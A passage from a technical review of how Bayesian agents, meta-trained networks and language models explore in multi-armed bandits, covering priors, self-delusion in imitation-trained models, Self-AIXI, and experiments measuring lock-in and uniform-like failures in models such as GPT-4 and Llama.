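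Even ordinary priors can justify very different behavior. A pessimistic prior can justify leaving an unknown arm alone, and an optimistic one can justify sticking with it. For example, an agent that persists after five failures in a row is playing optimally if it started from Beta(20,1). Simulations by Aslanides show that the prior has a similar effect in a larger task, a maze with one dispenser. When the agent's model allowed for only one dispenser, the agent stopped exploring once it had found it. When the model treated every tile as a separate and likely place for a dispenser, the same kind of agent kept exploring after finding the only one, and it earned less.

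Several choices together are more informative than one, because the same prior has to explain them all. Suppose an agent tries the unknown arm with three rounds left but, with the same record, doesn't try it with 20 rounds left. No prior over the arm's payout probability makes both choices optimal. An agent with 20 rounds could play the first three as it would in the short task and take the known arm in the other 17, so exploring must be worth at least as much with 20 rounds left as with three. We can run this test without specifying the prior. We can also test, without specifying the prior, whether the agent's choices change when the outcomes are reordered or the log is replaced with counts, as long as the agent believes that the arms are independent and their payout probabilities are fixed.

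That last condition is necessary because a sufficiently strange prior could include a belief that exploring is punished in 20-round tasks, or that a prompt with a summary describes a different kind of bandit. An experiment can therefore refute only the joint claim that the agent is Bayes-optimal and that its beliefs are consistent with the task description.

The exact rates in the table are harder to test because they depend on the shape of the prior. An experimenter can draw the payout probabilities from a known distribution and describe that distribution in the prompt, which gives the agent a definite prior to use. Alternatively, the experimenter can ask the agent to estimate each arm's payout probability and state its uncertainty, then check whether its choices follow from its answers. The button task does neither, so it doesn't determine the ideal rate of lock-in.

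## Why might a model trained on sequences explore like a Bayesian agent?

Nobody can compute AIXI, and even the Bayes-optimal policy for five buttons and 100 rounds is impractical to compute. A neural network might still come close to that policy without doing the calculation, if training had taught it which actions the calculation would produce. The theory behind this idea is meta-learning, in which researchers train one network on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new task from what it observes, without changing its weights. Whether and how such a network explores depends on the training target.

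### Predicting the next result

Suppose a network trains on results from many unknown arms like the one in the running example, each with a payout probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network processes one arm at a time, predicting each result from that arm's earlier results. It is never given the payout probability. Its loss on each result is the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to that result.

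Out of 900 such arms, about 450 succeed on the first pull. Good arms are over-represented among these, so about 300 of the 450 succeed again on the second. The network therefore minimizes its average loss by predicting a second success with probability 2/3, which is the mean of the Beta(2,1) posterior. The arms that remain after a first success already occur in the proportions that Bayes' rule gives, so nobody has to program the rule into the network. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) calls such training data "Bayes-filtered".

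They also give the general argument. Let $\theta$ be the hidden task, $P(\theta)$ the frequency with which it occurs in training, and $\pi(x)$ the probability that the network gives to a whole sequence of results $x$. The average loss is

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_x P(x\mid\theta)\,\big[-\log \pi(x)\big] \;=\; -\sum_x P(x)\log\pi(x), \qquad P(x)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta).$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $\pi = P$, so the ideal predictor is the Bayesian mixture $P$. $P$ has the same form as AIXI's mixture environment $\xi$, except that its prior is the frequency of each task in training instead of $2^{-K}$. To predict the next result, $P$ averages all the tasks' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

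Ortega and colleagues trained a network with only 20 memory cells this way on sequences of ten coin tosses. It was an LSTM, a type of network that updates an internal memory after each input. When they plotted its memory states in two dimensions, the states formed a lattice very similar to a grid of the possible numbers of heads and tails. The network had learned to keep something close to these counts, which are the sufficient statistic, although the loss function doesn't include them.

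### Training on reward

A network that predicts results doesn't choose anything. To train an agent, researchers let the network choose the actions and adjust its weights to raise its total reward. Each episode starts with a new hidden task, and training aims to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\;\mathbb E_{\pi,\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

The Bayes-optimal policy maximises this same quantity, with the training tasks as the prior and the episode length as the horizon. In the running example, the ideal network would therefore learn to try the unknown arm if episodes last three rounds but not if they last one.

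Finding this policy through training is harder than the formula suggests, because trying the unknown arm increases the total reward only if the network also stays with it after a success. Over three rounds, a network that tries the arm once and then takes the known arm regardless of the result earns 1.60, less than the 1.65 it would earn without exploring. Training could therefore stop the network from exploring before it learns to use the information. The method Ortega and colleagues describe starts with random actions and slowly reduces the randomness, so the network can learn each action's value before it settles on a policy.

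In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory on four two-armed bandit tasks with 20 rounds and a discount factor of 0.95. Rewards were Bernoulli in two tasks and normally distributed in the other two. For each task, they trained ten LSTM networks for 100 million steps and compared them over 500 episodes with an agent that followed the Gittins index. They compared average rewards instead of individual choices because several policies can be equally good. By this measure, the trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the Gittins agent. In sample episodes, a network also performed about as well as the Gittins agent for 30 rounds, ten more than in training.

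The evidence is slightly weaker than it sounds, because the Gittins index is optimal for a bandit that never ends, and this one lasted 20 rounds. At a discount factor of 0.95, the rounds after the 20th would carry 36% of the total weight, so near the end the index agent still explores to improve its rewards in rounds that won't happen. A network that maximised its reward over 20 rounds would explore less at that point. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the networks stop exploring as the task runs out, as a Bayes-optimal agent would, though the difference in reward is probably small.

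Mikulik and colleagues also compared the two kinds of agent internally, by training a small network to translate the memory states of one into those of the other. The LSTM's memory could be translated accurately into the reference agent's statistics, but the reverse translation was sometimes less accurate. They suspect that the LSTM stores sequences such as heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads in different states, even though both lead to the same posterior. Training doesn't penalise this as long as both states produce equally good choices. A trained network could therefore earn close to the ideal reward and still react to the order of past results in situations it didn't meet in training.

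Memory was important, since performance fell sharply when Mikulik and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a network that received only the last few rounds as input. They note that the theory applies only if the network can represent the optimal policy and training reaches it. Either condition may fail in more complex tasks, and they leave open what kind of suboptimal agent would result.

### Predicting the best action

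There is an easier way to train an agent if the designers know the best action in every training task. They hide the task from the network, let it act, and train it to predict what an expert who can see the task would do at each point. If $h$ is the history so far and $a^*$ the best action, the average loss after this history is

$$-\sum_a P(a^*=a\mid h)\,\log\pi(a\mid h),$$

which is smallest when

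$$\pi(a\mid h)=P(a^*=a\mid h)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid h)\,\mathbf 1[a\text{ is best in }\theta].$$

This is posterior sampling, since the network chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one.

In 2023, Lee and colleagues used this kind of training target for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. The model is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It predicts the best action from a record of interactions with a hidden task, so the same derivation applies.

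The training target therefore determines what kind of explorer results. For a three-round version of the running example, the ideal outputs are as follows.

| Training target | Before the first pull | After the unknown arm fails once |
|---|---|---|
| The unknown arm's next result | success with probability 0.50 | success with probability 0.33 |
| Total reward | pull the unknown arm | pull the known arm |
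| The better arm | unknown arm with probability 0.45 | unknown arm with probability 0.20 |

Exploration also depends on how the program that runs the network picks actions. The third network in the table does posterior sampling when the program samples from its action probabilities. With the same weights, it becomes greedy if the program always takes the most probable action, because it then takes the known arm, which has a probability of 0.55, in every round.

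In tasks with states, sampling a new action at every step can also make the network head for one possible goal at one step and another at the next, and so reach neither. Ortega and colleagues suggest updating the posterior only after a longer period, such as an episode, much as the convergence proof for posterior sampling in general environments requires.

Even training on reward doesn't necessarily produce a Bayes-optimal agent. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to meta-training that make agents sensitive to risk and to ambiguity (situations in which they lack knowledge). A Bayes-optimal agent considers these only where they affect its expected reward. An agent that is averse to ambiguity might avoid an unknown arm even when trying it would increase its expected total reward.

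### When the demonstrator knows more than the model

Language models start with pretraining, which is less controlled than these training schemes. The model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge collection of text. Much of this text records what people did, and they often knew things they didn't write down. For example, a technician who has seen a machine may write "replace the fuse" without describing any tests. A model trained on this text can imitate the technician's decision without having seen the machine.

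*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a game with two boxes to show how this can go wrong. One box contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box, and a model learns to predict the expert's choices and their results. Before any choice, the model correctly gives each box a probability of 1/2 of containing the prize. After the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is in box 1.

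Now the model plays the game itself and picks box 1 at random. This choice enters its record just as an expert's choice would. In the training data, every expert who opened box 1 found the prize, so the model predicts with certainty that it will find the prize too. It would have made the same prediction if it had picked box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

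They give a bandit example that shows what this does to exploration. Five arms are equally likely to be the best. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. A somewhat unreliable expert chooses the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose that a model trained on this expert's records tries arm 3 and it fails. There are two ways to update:

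$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a) \qquad\text{(own action as evidence)}$$

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a) \qquad\text{(own action as intervention)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the best arm, $a$ is the action and $o$ is the result. The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$, from the theory of causality, means that the agent set the action itself, without knowing $\theta$.

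The second update is correct. After the failure, it lowers the probability that arm 3 is best from 20% to about 8%, while the first update raises it to 33%. The expert is six times as likely to choose an arm if it is the best one, but a failure is only three times as likely if the arm is not the best, so the false evidence from the choice outweighs the true evidence from the result. Under the first update, each further failure of arm 3 doubles the odds that it is best. After five failures in a row, the deluded model is 89% sure that arm 3 is best, while a model that updates correctly puts the probability at about one in a thousand.

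Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. One deluded run was rewarded in only 5 of the 20 rounds, yet it chose arm 3 in every round from the third onwards and never tried the best arm. Another settled on a different wrong arm, and the third found the best one. All three runs with the correct update were mostly choosing the best arm by the end. Six runs are only an illustration, but the run that stayed on arm 3 shows complete lock-in that neither a short horizon nor a pessimistic prior caused.

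The correction leaves the probability of the agent's own past actions out of the posterior. The agent then learns only from the results of its actions, and sampling its next action from the corrected prediction amounts to posterior sampling over the expert's policies. This is easy to do when the whole model is a short list of probabilities. A trained network has no such list, and a bare sequence of symbols doesn't indicate which ones the network itself produced.

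Ortega and colleagues therefore propose building the correction into training, using a method they call counterfactual teaching. The model predicts the expert's action and then takes an action of its own. The expert, who knows the hidden task, reveals what he would have done at that point, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to that action. Because the model's own actions determine the histories it trains on, it learns that those actions carry no information about the task. The recipe for predicting the best action uses the same arrangement and avoids the delusion for the same reason.

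Recorded demonstrations can't replace the live expert. If the model chooses arm 4 where the recorded expert chose arm 3, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Another record may start with arm 4, but that expert probably chose it because it was the best arm in a different task. More data doesn't solve this, since every record comes from an expert who knew which arm was best. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning an adaptive policy from demonstrations alone an open problem.

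A related flaw affects methods that train a model on records labelled with their final score, then prompt it to continue from a high target score. Ortega and colleagues point out that the model treats the target as a fact about the task. A model that reads "this run earned 90 points out of 100" could infer that it is playing a bandit with at least one arm that gives very high rewards, although the target was chosen without testing any arms.

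This problem doesn't arise if the demonstrators knew no more than the model does, because their choices then give no extra information about the hidden task and the two updates produce the same result. A model that imitates people who are learning by trial and error would therefore also imitate their exploration, including its faults. The difference between the updates is also small when observations quickly reveal the task. In bandits they don't, because a single reward of 0 or 1 carries little information, so delusions could do real harm there.

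It is unclear how much of this applies to today's language model agents. The prompt usually tells the model that the past choices are its own, and later training can teach it to use that fact. In a Google DeepMind review, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) describe reinforcement learning from human feedback and self-play as attempts to correct the mismatch, but say there is still no principled correction that works at scale. They also report a newer proposal by Ortega, which extends universal prediction to records of interaction and updates beliefs only on the world's responses. Ortega proves that the total divergence between the agent's actions and the target actions is finite. Nobody has tested the proposal in practice yet.

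### An agent that predicts itself

AIXI finds its actions by searching through every possible future, which no trained network does. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define a variant called Self-AIXI that replaces most of this search with learning. It keeps AIXI's mixture over environments and adds a second mixture over policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions. In each round, it

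1. estimates, for each available action, how much reward would follow if it then behaved as it predicts it will,
2. takes the action with the highest estimate,
3. updates its prediction of itself with the action it took.

The agent estimates that each choice it makes is at least as good as what it had predicted it would do. It then updates its prediction of its own behavior to include the improvement, and its next choice builds on that. The delusion doesn't arise because the agent's actions update only its mixture over policies, and its percepts update only its mixture over environments.

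Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's goes to zero, but the proof needs a condition that they only conjecture holds. Roughly, the condition is that no single action leads to situations where the agent falls much further short of the ideal than it does now. This matters for exploration because the agent values information only if it expects to use it. In the running example, if the agent predicts that it will take the known arm in rounds two and three whatever happens, trying the unknown arm first is worth only 1.60, against 1.65 for the known arm. So it doesn't explore, and it never corrects its prediction of what it would do after a success.

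In experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI did better than one of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two others. Self-AIXI's theoretical target is still AIXI, so even if the condition holds, it shares AIXI's tendency to stop exploring once it has found something good enough.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build on Self-AIXI but let the agent's own actions count as evidence about the world. This can be reasonable when the world contains similar agents. If an agent plays a game against a copy of itself, its decision to cooperate is good evidence that the copy will cooperate too. In a bandit, the agent's choice isn't evidence about the payout probabilities, so the correction by Ortega and colleagues still applies. Meulemans and colleagues see their agents as a theoretical model of current AI agents, since a language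 model also predicts actions and observations with the same network.

### Do language models approach AIXI?

Some researchers think this means language models could lead to universal agents. AIXI Labs, a new AI safety organisation, said in its founding announcement that agents trained by reinforcement learning over long horizons "converge towards some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful. In the comments, a member of the group calls language models the best known approximation of AIXI. The announcement presents the convergence as a belief that still needs a rigorous argument. It lists open questions about how closely agents would converge, how limits on computation affect their preference for simple explanations, and how to model an agent that reasons about itself as it improves.

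Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make a weaker claim in *From AGI to ASI*, where they treat Universal AI, the theory that includes AIXI, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. Such an endpoint can be a useful reference even if no present system is near it.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* gives the most detailed argument for the predictive half of the claim. Text, code and mathematics come from many different processes, so a model that predicts them all well has to infer which process produced the sequence it is given. In the ideal case, it would predict like a Bayesian mixture over those processes. One theorem in the review shows that, under mild conditions, a mixture of sequences generated by random programs on a universal computer remains universal even if the choice of programs strongly favours certain kinds of structure. A human slant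 in the training data therefore doesn't rule out universal prediction in principle, although no real collection of text covers the output of every program.

The review supports this with evidence from models of very different sizes. Small networks closely match exact Bayesian predictors on sources such as coins whose bias changes at unknown times. Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained on text, can compress images to 48.0% of their size and audio to 21.0%, compared with 61.7% for PNG, a specialised image format, and 30.3% for FLAC, a specialised audio format. Chinchilla's figures leave out the size of the model itself, which is greater than the space it saves. The review mostly covers its authors' own work, and good compression shows that a model predicts well, but not that it does so by anything like Bayesian updating.

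In an informal 2025 test, GPT-2 models predicted 10,000 binary sequences generated by random programs nearly as well as a transformer trained on such sequences, and much better than simple statistical models. But that transformer had received only about a tenth of the training used in the original work, and larger GPT-2 models weren't consistently better than smaller ones. The result is consistent with text models having acquired a general ability to predict, but it doesn't show whether they approximate universal prediction or use some other method that works well on these sequences.

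Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their theory gives no guarantee for inputs outside the training distribution. In one experiment, transformers matched the exact Bayesian predictor on sequences of up to 256 symbols, the length used in training, but failed badly on sequences of 1,024. LSTMs got worse more gradually, and the exact predictor stayed accurate. Similarly, an agent that explores well in 20-round tasks could fail in 200-round ones. They also note that even within the training distribution, limited capacity, data and optimisation leave a gap between the trained model and the ideal predictor. Their review cites a test in which large language models systematically violated a condition that Bayesian prediction must meet.

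The remaining gaps concern action. Training on recorded data gives a model no incentive to explore, because its predictions never change what it sees next. The review also lists causal delusions and a "knowing–doing gap". In the LMAct benchmark, the leading models of the time could explain how to play tic-tac-toe optimally but often failed to do it, and more expert demonstrations frequently didn't help. LMAct doesn't attribute the gap to delusions in particular. The result still matters for tests of exploration, because a model that describes the right strategy may not follow it.

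A reply to the AIXI Labs announcement questions whether practical training aims at the problem that AIXI solves. The commenter finds it plausible that one can define a series of ever more powerful agents that converges to something like AIXI, but sees little reason to believe that systems trained with today's methods form such a series. AIXI maximises a given reward, whereas developers use reward as a signal to bring about the behaviour they want, and keep or change a training method according to how well the signal works. They have settled on pretraining followed by reinforcement learning in separate episodes, partly because behaviour within one episode is fairly easy to judge. On this view, a better model of the situation is an assistance game, in which the agent has to work out what a person wants.

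The reply is a good reason to doubt that language models will come to resemble AIXI in general. It has less force for bandits, where the prompt states what counts as reward and leaves the agent little to misread, but its point about episodes is still important. Training on the total reward of each episode favours exploration that increases reward before the episode ends, and does not reward gathering information that becomes useful only in a later one. Episodes in which the right answer is already in the prompt do not reward exploration at all. Even a model that training had brought close to Bayes-optimal behaviour could therefore explore too little in a 100-round bandit if its training tasks seldom rewarded a long search.

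## How do language models behave in multi-armed bandits?

Most work on this question builds on the button task that Krishnamurthy and colleagues published in 2024. The three models they tested are out of date, so the failure rates they found are a poor guide to current models. But later studies reuse their task and measures, and the 2024 results also show how easily a bandit experiment can mislead.

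### The five-button test

In this task, one of the five buttons pays out with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The prompt tells the model how many rounds there are but not the probabilities. Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied the prompt in five ways:

- The story is about pressing buttons or about showing advertisements to website visitors.
- The framing is neutral or advises the model to balance exploration and exploitation.
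- The history is a list of every past round or a summary with the number of presses and the average reward for each button.
- The answer is a single button or a set of probabilities, from which the program then draws a button.
- The model answers immediately or first reasons step by step, which researchers call chain-of-thought.

This gives $2^5 = 32$ prompt designs. The basic design uses the first option for all five choices. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. At temperature 0 the model always produces the most probable text, and at temperature 1 it samples from its own probabilities.

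The models were the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a compressed version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. GPT-3.5 played 20 runs of 100 rounds for each of 48 combinations of prompt and temperature. GPT-4 cost about ten times as much, so it played only ten runs for each of ten representative combinations.

For comparison, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran greedy, UCB and posterior sampling 1,000 times each. Their UCB uses a bonus of $\sqrt{1/n_a}$, which is much smaller than the usual one. Given a choice between an unknown arm and one known to pay 0.55, it would stop choosing the unknown arm after four failures in a row, compared with about twenty under the usual bonus.

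### Why total reward was too noisy

100 rounds and ten runs are too few to compare agents by total reward. Even if an agent presses the same button throughout, luck moves the total of a single run by about 5 payouts in either direction, and the median totals of UCB and greedy differ by only 3. Greedy's totals vary even more, because it presses the best button almost all the time in some runs and a worse one almost all the time in others.

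More runs would help, but every round of every run needs a separate query to the model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore looked for patterns of behaviour that show up in short experiments and predict failure in long ones. They used three measures:

- The suffix failure frequency is the share of runs in which the agent never chooses the best arm from round $t$ onwards. They usually set $t$ to the halfway point.
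- The minimum arm share is $K \cdot \min_a n_a / T$, averaged over runs, where $n_a$ is the number of times the agent chose arm $a$. It is 1 if the agent chooses all arms equally often and 0 if it never tries one of them.
- The greedy share is the fraction of rounds in which the agent chooses an arm with the highest average reward so far.

The suffix failure frequency measures lock-in, and the minimum arm share catches the opposite problem, an agent that keeps trying everything and never settles.

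The table shows the results at 100 rounds. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the expected reward for always pressing a worse button and 1 is the expected reward for always pressing the best one.

| Agent | Median reward | Suffix failures | Minimum arm share | Greedy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
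| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, temperature 1 | 0.70 | 40% | 0.04 | 46% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, answers with probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| GPT-4, most successful prompt | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

### What the models did

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best button in half of its runs, about as often as the greedy algorithm, yet its median reward was higher than that of any baseline. The runs were split between those where it settled on the best button almost immediately, losing very little reward to exploration, and those where it hardly ever pressed that button. With only 100 rounds per run, the lucky runs can obscure how much reward the unlucky ones lost.

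In a longer experiment with 20 runs of 500 rounds each, more than 60% of the runs ended in a suffix failure, and GPT-4 earned much less reward than UCB or posterior sampling.

Seven of the ten GPT-4 combinations had suffix failures, in 20% to 70% of runs. Two of the other three, whose prompts requested probabilities, had the opposite problem, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a uniform-like failure. The model kept pressing all five buttons about equally often instead of moving towards the best one. When the researchers extended this kind of experiment to 200 rounds, the minimum arm share fell over time for the baselines but not for GPT-4.

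Only one combination of prompt design and temperature avoided both failures. The prompts advised GPT-4 to explore, summarised the history, and ended with a reminder to reason step by step, and the temperature was 0. In a follow-up with 40 runs of 200 rounds, GPT-4 had suffix failures in 3% of runs with this combination, compared with 12% when it got the full list of rounds instead of a summary.

The successful design did not work for the weaker models. With nearly the same prompt, GPT-3.5 had suffix failures in 85% of runs and chose greedily in every round. Llama 2 failed in at least half of its runs under every design. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 did not solve the problem either. With the basic prompt, it cut GPT-3.5's suffix failures from 50% to zero but raised its minimum arm share from 0.16 to 0.41, replacing one failure with the other.

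Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried a shorter test, which showed an agent a history of 30 rounds and recorded only its next choice. The results depended too much on where the history came from. UCB chose the least-tried arm 46% of the time when the history came from random play, but only 9% of the time when it came from UCB's own play. No single rate of exploration can serve as a standard for models, so researchers have to examine whole runs.

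### Why an easy bandit can't show good exploration

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also used an easier bandit with four arms, one paying out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. GPT-4 had no suffix failures in the button version, and most of its rewards were close to the maximum. But the greedy algorithm also did well, with a median reward of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for UCB and 0.84 for posterior sampling.

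Greedy most often gets stuck when the best arm gives nothing on its first pull and another arm pays out, because the other arm's average can then never fall back to 0. The probability of this is

$$0.4 \times (1 - 0.6^4) = 0.35$$

in the five-button task and

$$0.25 \times (1 - 0.75^3) = 0.14$$

in the easy one. Other unlucky sequences bring the observed rates to 48% and 19%. So in the easy bandit, greedy ends up on the right arm in about four runs out of five, and in those runs it spends almost nothing on exploration. The median doesn't register how badly the fifth run goes.

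In six of the nine GPT-4 combinations in that test, the model chose greedily in at least 93% of rounds. Each combination had only three runs, and a purely greedy agent would get through three runs without a suffix failure about half the time. Together, the results suggest that GPT-4 explored slightly more than a greedy agent would. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that very little exploration is enough in an easy bandit, and they warn against treating success there as evidence of the ability that harder bandits require. The same reasoning explains why Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 quickly identified the better of two arms when their payout probabilities differed by 0.6.

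In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) varied the gap between the two arms' payout probabilities in two-armed bandits. GPT-4 was competitive with UCB and posterior sampling when the gap was 0.4 or 0.6, but it struggled when the gap was 0.2. They take this as a sign that the model has trouble detecting small statistical differences. However, an agent that commits to an arm too early would produce the same pattern, because the number of pulls needed to tell two arms apart grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. A gap of 0.2 needs about nine times as many pulls as a gap of 0.6. Sasso and colleagues didn't include a greedy baseline, which would have shown how much of the success at large gaps requires exploration.

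They also compared two instructions in bandits with three and five arms, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5. One told the model to maximise its reward "by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success", and the other "by finding out which arm has the highest probability of success". With the first wording, the models often committed early to worse arms. GPT-4 with the second wording had the lowest regret of the models. The study extends the founding study to other gaps but not to newer systems, since all four models were already old when it appeared in 2025.

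### Models that reason before answering

The largest change since 2024 is that many models now generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three such models, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, and three that answer without this reasoning. In the simplest task, the agent chooses between two arms for ten rounds. Each arm's average reward comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and individual rewards vary around it with a standard deviation of about 3.2.

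Over 300 runs per model, the models all did well, as did the 45 people they were compared with. The differences in regret were about the size of a single wrong choice. But this bandit is also easy. After one pull of each arm, the higher reward comes from the better arm about 90% of the time. When it doesn't, the two arms are usually so similar that choosing the worse one adds little regret.

Zhang and colleagues then extended the task to 300 rounds, which gives small mistakes time to add up. With reasoning turned on, the models' regret came close to UCB's. This is the best result so far for recent models without special training, though the task had only two arms, and their average rewards were usually far apart. Average regret can also hide occasional runs that go very badly. *When Greedy Wins* (2025), a study of models trained on bandits, makes this point and also counts suffix failures,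 which Zhang and colleagues don't report.

Researchers estimated how quickly each model's random exploration fades by fitting a formula in which the random part of a choice shrinks in proportion to $1/(k+1)^{\alpha}$, where $k$ is the number of times the agent has pulled the arm. A value of $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the best guarantee on regret as the task grows very long. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had values near 0, so their random exploration hardly faded. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's value from 0.288 to 0.391. The value for o3-mini was above 0.5, so by this standard it committed too soon to arms that did well early. A Bayes-optimal agent, however, could rightly settle sooner in a short task or when the arms' average rewards are far apart.

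In a harder task, the average rewards of four arms drifted over 300 rounds. People had the lowest regret. Reasoning brought the models closer to people, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did better than the standard algorithms. UCB and posterior sampling are weaker baselines here, however, because in their usual form they assume that the average rewards don't change.

### Small models and the newest ones

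Small models without reasoning can still fail completely. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) tested Llama-3.1 8B on a bandit with the same payout probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, but ran it for 500 rounds. At temperature 0, the model had suffix failures in 90% of its 20 runs, compared with 46.5% for the greedy algorithm. It chose the best arm in 10% of all rounds. These results are consistent with the model picking an arm in the first round of each run, never switching, and happening to pick the best arm in two of the 20 runs.

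At temperature 1, the failure rate was still 85%. At 1.5, it fell to zero, and the model's regret fell from 90 to about 35, better than greedy's 49 but well above UCB's 18. A moderate temperature helps so little partly because it adds randomness to the wording, and many wordings lead to the same action. *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024) reports a related pattern in a two-armed bandit, where the agent's choices quickly became less varied in every configuration, before it had enough evidence to settle on an arm.

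*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three more recent models on a much simpler problem, and two did well. The three arms paid exactly 75, 50 and 25 and had random strings as labels, and the prompt summarised the average reward of each. Regret ranged from 0 for always choosing the best arm to 1 for always choosing the worst. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15, the same as UCB, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.15 or 0.16, depending on the story in the prompt. OLMo-3.1 32B did worse, scoring 0.29 to 0.47. Because the rewards had no noise, one pull of each arm is enough to identify the best, so the test only shows whether a model tries every arm once.

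Nobody appears to have published a test of the leading models of 2026 on a standard bandit like the five-button task. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) comes closest. It tests models including Opus 4.7, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, run with little or no reasoning, in a simulated laboratory campaign. The agent has 60 noisy measurements to find a good candidate among 160,000, most of which don't work. It can test new candidates or repeat earlier measurements. Only the true quality of its final pick counts, so the task is closer to best-arm identification than to an ordinary bandit.

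In the main version of the task, Opus 4.7 used 75% of its measurements to retest candidates, compared with 44% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two simple scripted strategies used 24% and 38% for retesting, and both ended with better picks than any of the five models. On data from a real protein, however, GPT-6.1 Sol's average pick was slightly better than the best script's, though that lead is uncertain.

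Karim and Keon's results show that recent models can still divide a fixed budget badly, and that they don't all err in the same direction. The results don't establish that Opus 4.7 would get stuck on one arm of a bandit, though. The models that repeated too many measurements did so less when Karim and Keon gave them a list of untried candidates, which suggests that they had run short of new ones to propose, whereas a bandit prompt already lists every arm.

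### Do suffix failures show that a model isn't Bayesian?

Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not include a Bayes-optimal baseline, and an optimal agent also sometimes abandons the best arm. It has less reason to explore in the second half of a task, where suffix failures are measured, so its suffix failure rate is probably higher than the two baselines' rates of 1% and 2%. Nobody seems to have published the optimal agent's rate for the five-button task.

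A simple case shows how often a Bayes-optimal agent can permanently abandon the better arm. One arm always pays 0.5, the other has a uniform prior on its success probability, and the agent discounts at $\gamma = 0.95$, so it looks about 20 rounds ahead. The Gittins indices in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* imply that the agent should keep trying the unknown arm as long as that arm has at most one more failure than successes. After five successes, the agent should tolerate two more failures than successes. If this rule also holds for longer records, then in about 40% of runs an optimal agent permanently abandons an arm that pays 0.6 on average. This falls to about 1% for an arm that pays 0.9.

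GPT-4's 50% failure rate is therefore not proof of a mistake by itself. Ten runs is also a small sample, and with five failures the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. If an optimal agent failed in 30% of runs, it would fail in five or more out of ten about 15% of the time.

GPT-4's failure rates at different game lengths are harder to reconcile with optimal play. The prompt includes the number of rounds, and a Bayes-optimal agent with more rounds should explore more and lock in less often. GPT-4's failure rate was 50% at 100 rounds and more than 60% at 500. The two samples are too small to establish an increase, but they don't show the large drop one would expect.

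With the basic prompt, GPT-4 chose a button with the highest average reward so far in only 52% of rounds, which is also strange for an agent that so often settles on one button. An optimal agent passes over such a button only to learn more about another one. But GPT-4's least-pressed button got fewer than one press per run on average, so in at least three of the ten runs it never tried one of the buttons. It often seems to have stayed with a familiar button that looked worse than another, which neither earns the most reward now nor teaches the agent much.

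Uniform-like failures are even stronger evidence that a model isn't exploring Bayes-optimally. A pessimistic prior can justify abandoning an arm early, but no ordinary prior justifies choosing all five arms about equally often until round 200, when almost no time remains to use what the agent learns.

Llama-3.1 8B seems to have failed an even simpler test, switching arms when the first pull fails. If it really stayed with its first arm in every run, 18 of the 20 runs began on an arm that fails 60% of the time, so the first pull probably failed in about 11 of them. An agent that believes the arms are independent and has no initial reason to prefer one should switch after such a failure, because the failed arm is now less attractive than an untried one. A pessimistic prior could explain staying after a success, but not after an initial failure.

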